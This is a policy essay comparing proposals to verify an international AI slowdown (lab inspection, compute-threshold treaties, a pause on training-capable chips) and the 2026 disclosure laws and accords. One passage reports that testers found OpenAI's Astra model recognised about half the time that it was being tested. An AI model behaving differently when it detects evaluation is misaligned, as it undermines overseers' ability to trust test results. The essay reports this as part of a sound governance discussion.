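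AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes the other extreme, "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies, with access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of computing. They could look at everything but not change anything. This would give far better evidence of intent than any chip can, because staff write about their plans and doubts in messages. It might even verify a ban on letting AI do AI research, which a compute limit can't. But it would show each government nearly everything the other's companies know, so agreement would be hardest when the two sides were closest to a decisive advantage.

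### Stopping the runs or stopping the chips

The MIRI draft treaty avoids arguments about purpose by forbidding most of the activity. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Members would use diplomatic pressure and sanctions against overt violators and states outside the treaty, and could go on to disrupt their projects.

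At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about three weeks to reach the lower threshold and more than five and a half years to reach the upper one, so a hidden cluster of legal size poses little danger at first. But MIRI cites a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could match what a 10^24 FLOP run achieves today in about eleven weeks.

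This is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient AI. Only thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so intelligence agencies and interviewers could keep track of many of them. Research would still be much harder to observe than a data centre, and harder to condemn in public, since a violation might consist of writing an idea on a whiteboard. MIRI concedes that the draft could leak sensitive information, that governments could misuse the monitoring, and that there is not yet the political will to adopt the draft. It proposes starting with transparency measures and adding to them in stages.

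In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed instead to halt production of the chips that can train frontier models. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explain that factories would switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models but lack what is needed to train new ones. These chips might accept only models that had passed safety tests, or have one approved model built in. The "hardwired pause" would last about ten years. Governments would have to register and monitor existing chips until they could retire them, which Fithian thinks is feasible because companies report such expensive equipment to the tax authorities.

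The pause would make violations easier to stigmatize because military and civilian uses would be easier to tell apart. Training-capable chips now have so many innocent uses that owning one, like owning chlorine, proves nothing. Years into a pause, a new training-capable chip would be more like sarin, because an honest company could run its products on other hardware. People could then condemn the chip's maker without understanding what anyone meant to train.

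Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, and concludes that nobody could easily hide a violation on that scale. He accepts that the verification tools will take time to become reliable. In an opinion article in Mint, three of the researchers make the length of the pause depend partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about two after ten years. A pause would probably slow the improvement, since researchers need chips for their experiments, but a long pause would require slowing it a great deal. The three also propose "scientific preserves" where researchers could openly use training chips under international control, and warn that the companies with approved models could become monopolists.

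NIPP, an American defence think tank, objects to the whole approach. It considers AI a general-purpose technology, over which countries compete through compute, factories, talent and energy, and thinks treaties that count and cap weapons don't suit such a technology. This objection is stronger against limits on research than against limits on hardware, because chips and factories can be counted. It is strongest as a prediction about motives, because a government that sees AI as the basis of its whole economy will give up more to avoid a cap on AI than a cap on missiles.

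### Who learns what under the rules of 2026

No government has agreed to anything like these proposals. The arrangements that do exist mostly send information to regulators, auditors or other governments:

| Arrangement | What developers reveal, and to whom | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Very large models and serious incidents, to the European Commission | Which models are on the Commission's list |
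| California's frontier AI law | Serious incidents and summaries of internal risks, to a state emergency office | A safety framework, a report on each new released model and anonymised yearly summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, to a state office within 72 hours | A safety framework |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily work, to outsiders whom the company admits | What the evaluators are free to publish |
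| White House accord | Internal controls, to an outside auditor and a board committee | What the companies choose to release |
| US–China incident channel | Serious incidents, between governments | What either government announces |

The European law comes closest to a duty to declare. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a general-purpose model has taken or will take more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models and fine companies. But the law covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes. A company that trained a model in secret and kept it, or gave it to its country's defence ministry, could fall outside the law altogether, and those are the attempts at superintelligence that a norm would most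 need to expose.

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train with more than 10^26 FLOP. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. The state receives incident reports in confidence, so an official could know about a serious incident long before voters do. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. A developer that publishes a misleading safety framework can be sued, so the framework carries some weight as evidence of what the company knew.

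Evaluators with an employee's access could see far more than a regulator who reads reports. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. How much this adds to stigma depends on the evaluators' contracts. METR and Redwood could read transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, but could not investigate how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. The model had recognised about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. Those testers were not embedded in the company, and the account is second-hand, but it shows the limits of access without the power to block a release. Publication also let outsiders hold the testers' doubts against OpenAI.

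The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor who found a secret project would report it to a committee of the company's own board. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing operates after something has gone wrong, and a bid for superintelligence that went according to plan might never count as an incident. The two governments could also use the channel to settle a matter quietly, which may be wise during a crisis but would give other countries no evidence to judge by.

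In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. In its report on their letter, the Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Fist, Khan and colleagues summarise that report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and write that no policy should systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries. Voluntary disclosure does not meet that standard, and a disclosure requirement that applied equally to everyone would do better.

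A modest version of transparency would need no inspectors at first. Each government could notify the other before any training run above an agreed size began on its territory, and both could publish the notices a few months later. Competitors would learn something about each laboratory's schedule, though they could often have guessed it by then. The public would hear of each declared run late, but would hear of it even if the developer never released the model. Journalists, satellite analysts and former employees could check the list against what they had seen, and any large run missing from it would need an explanation.
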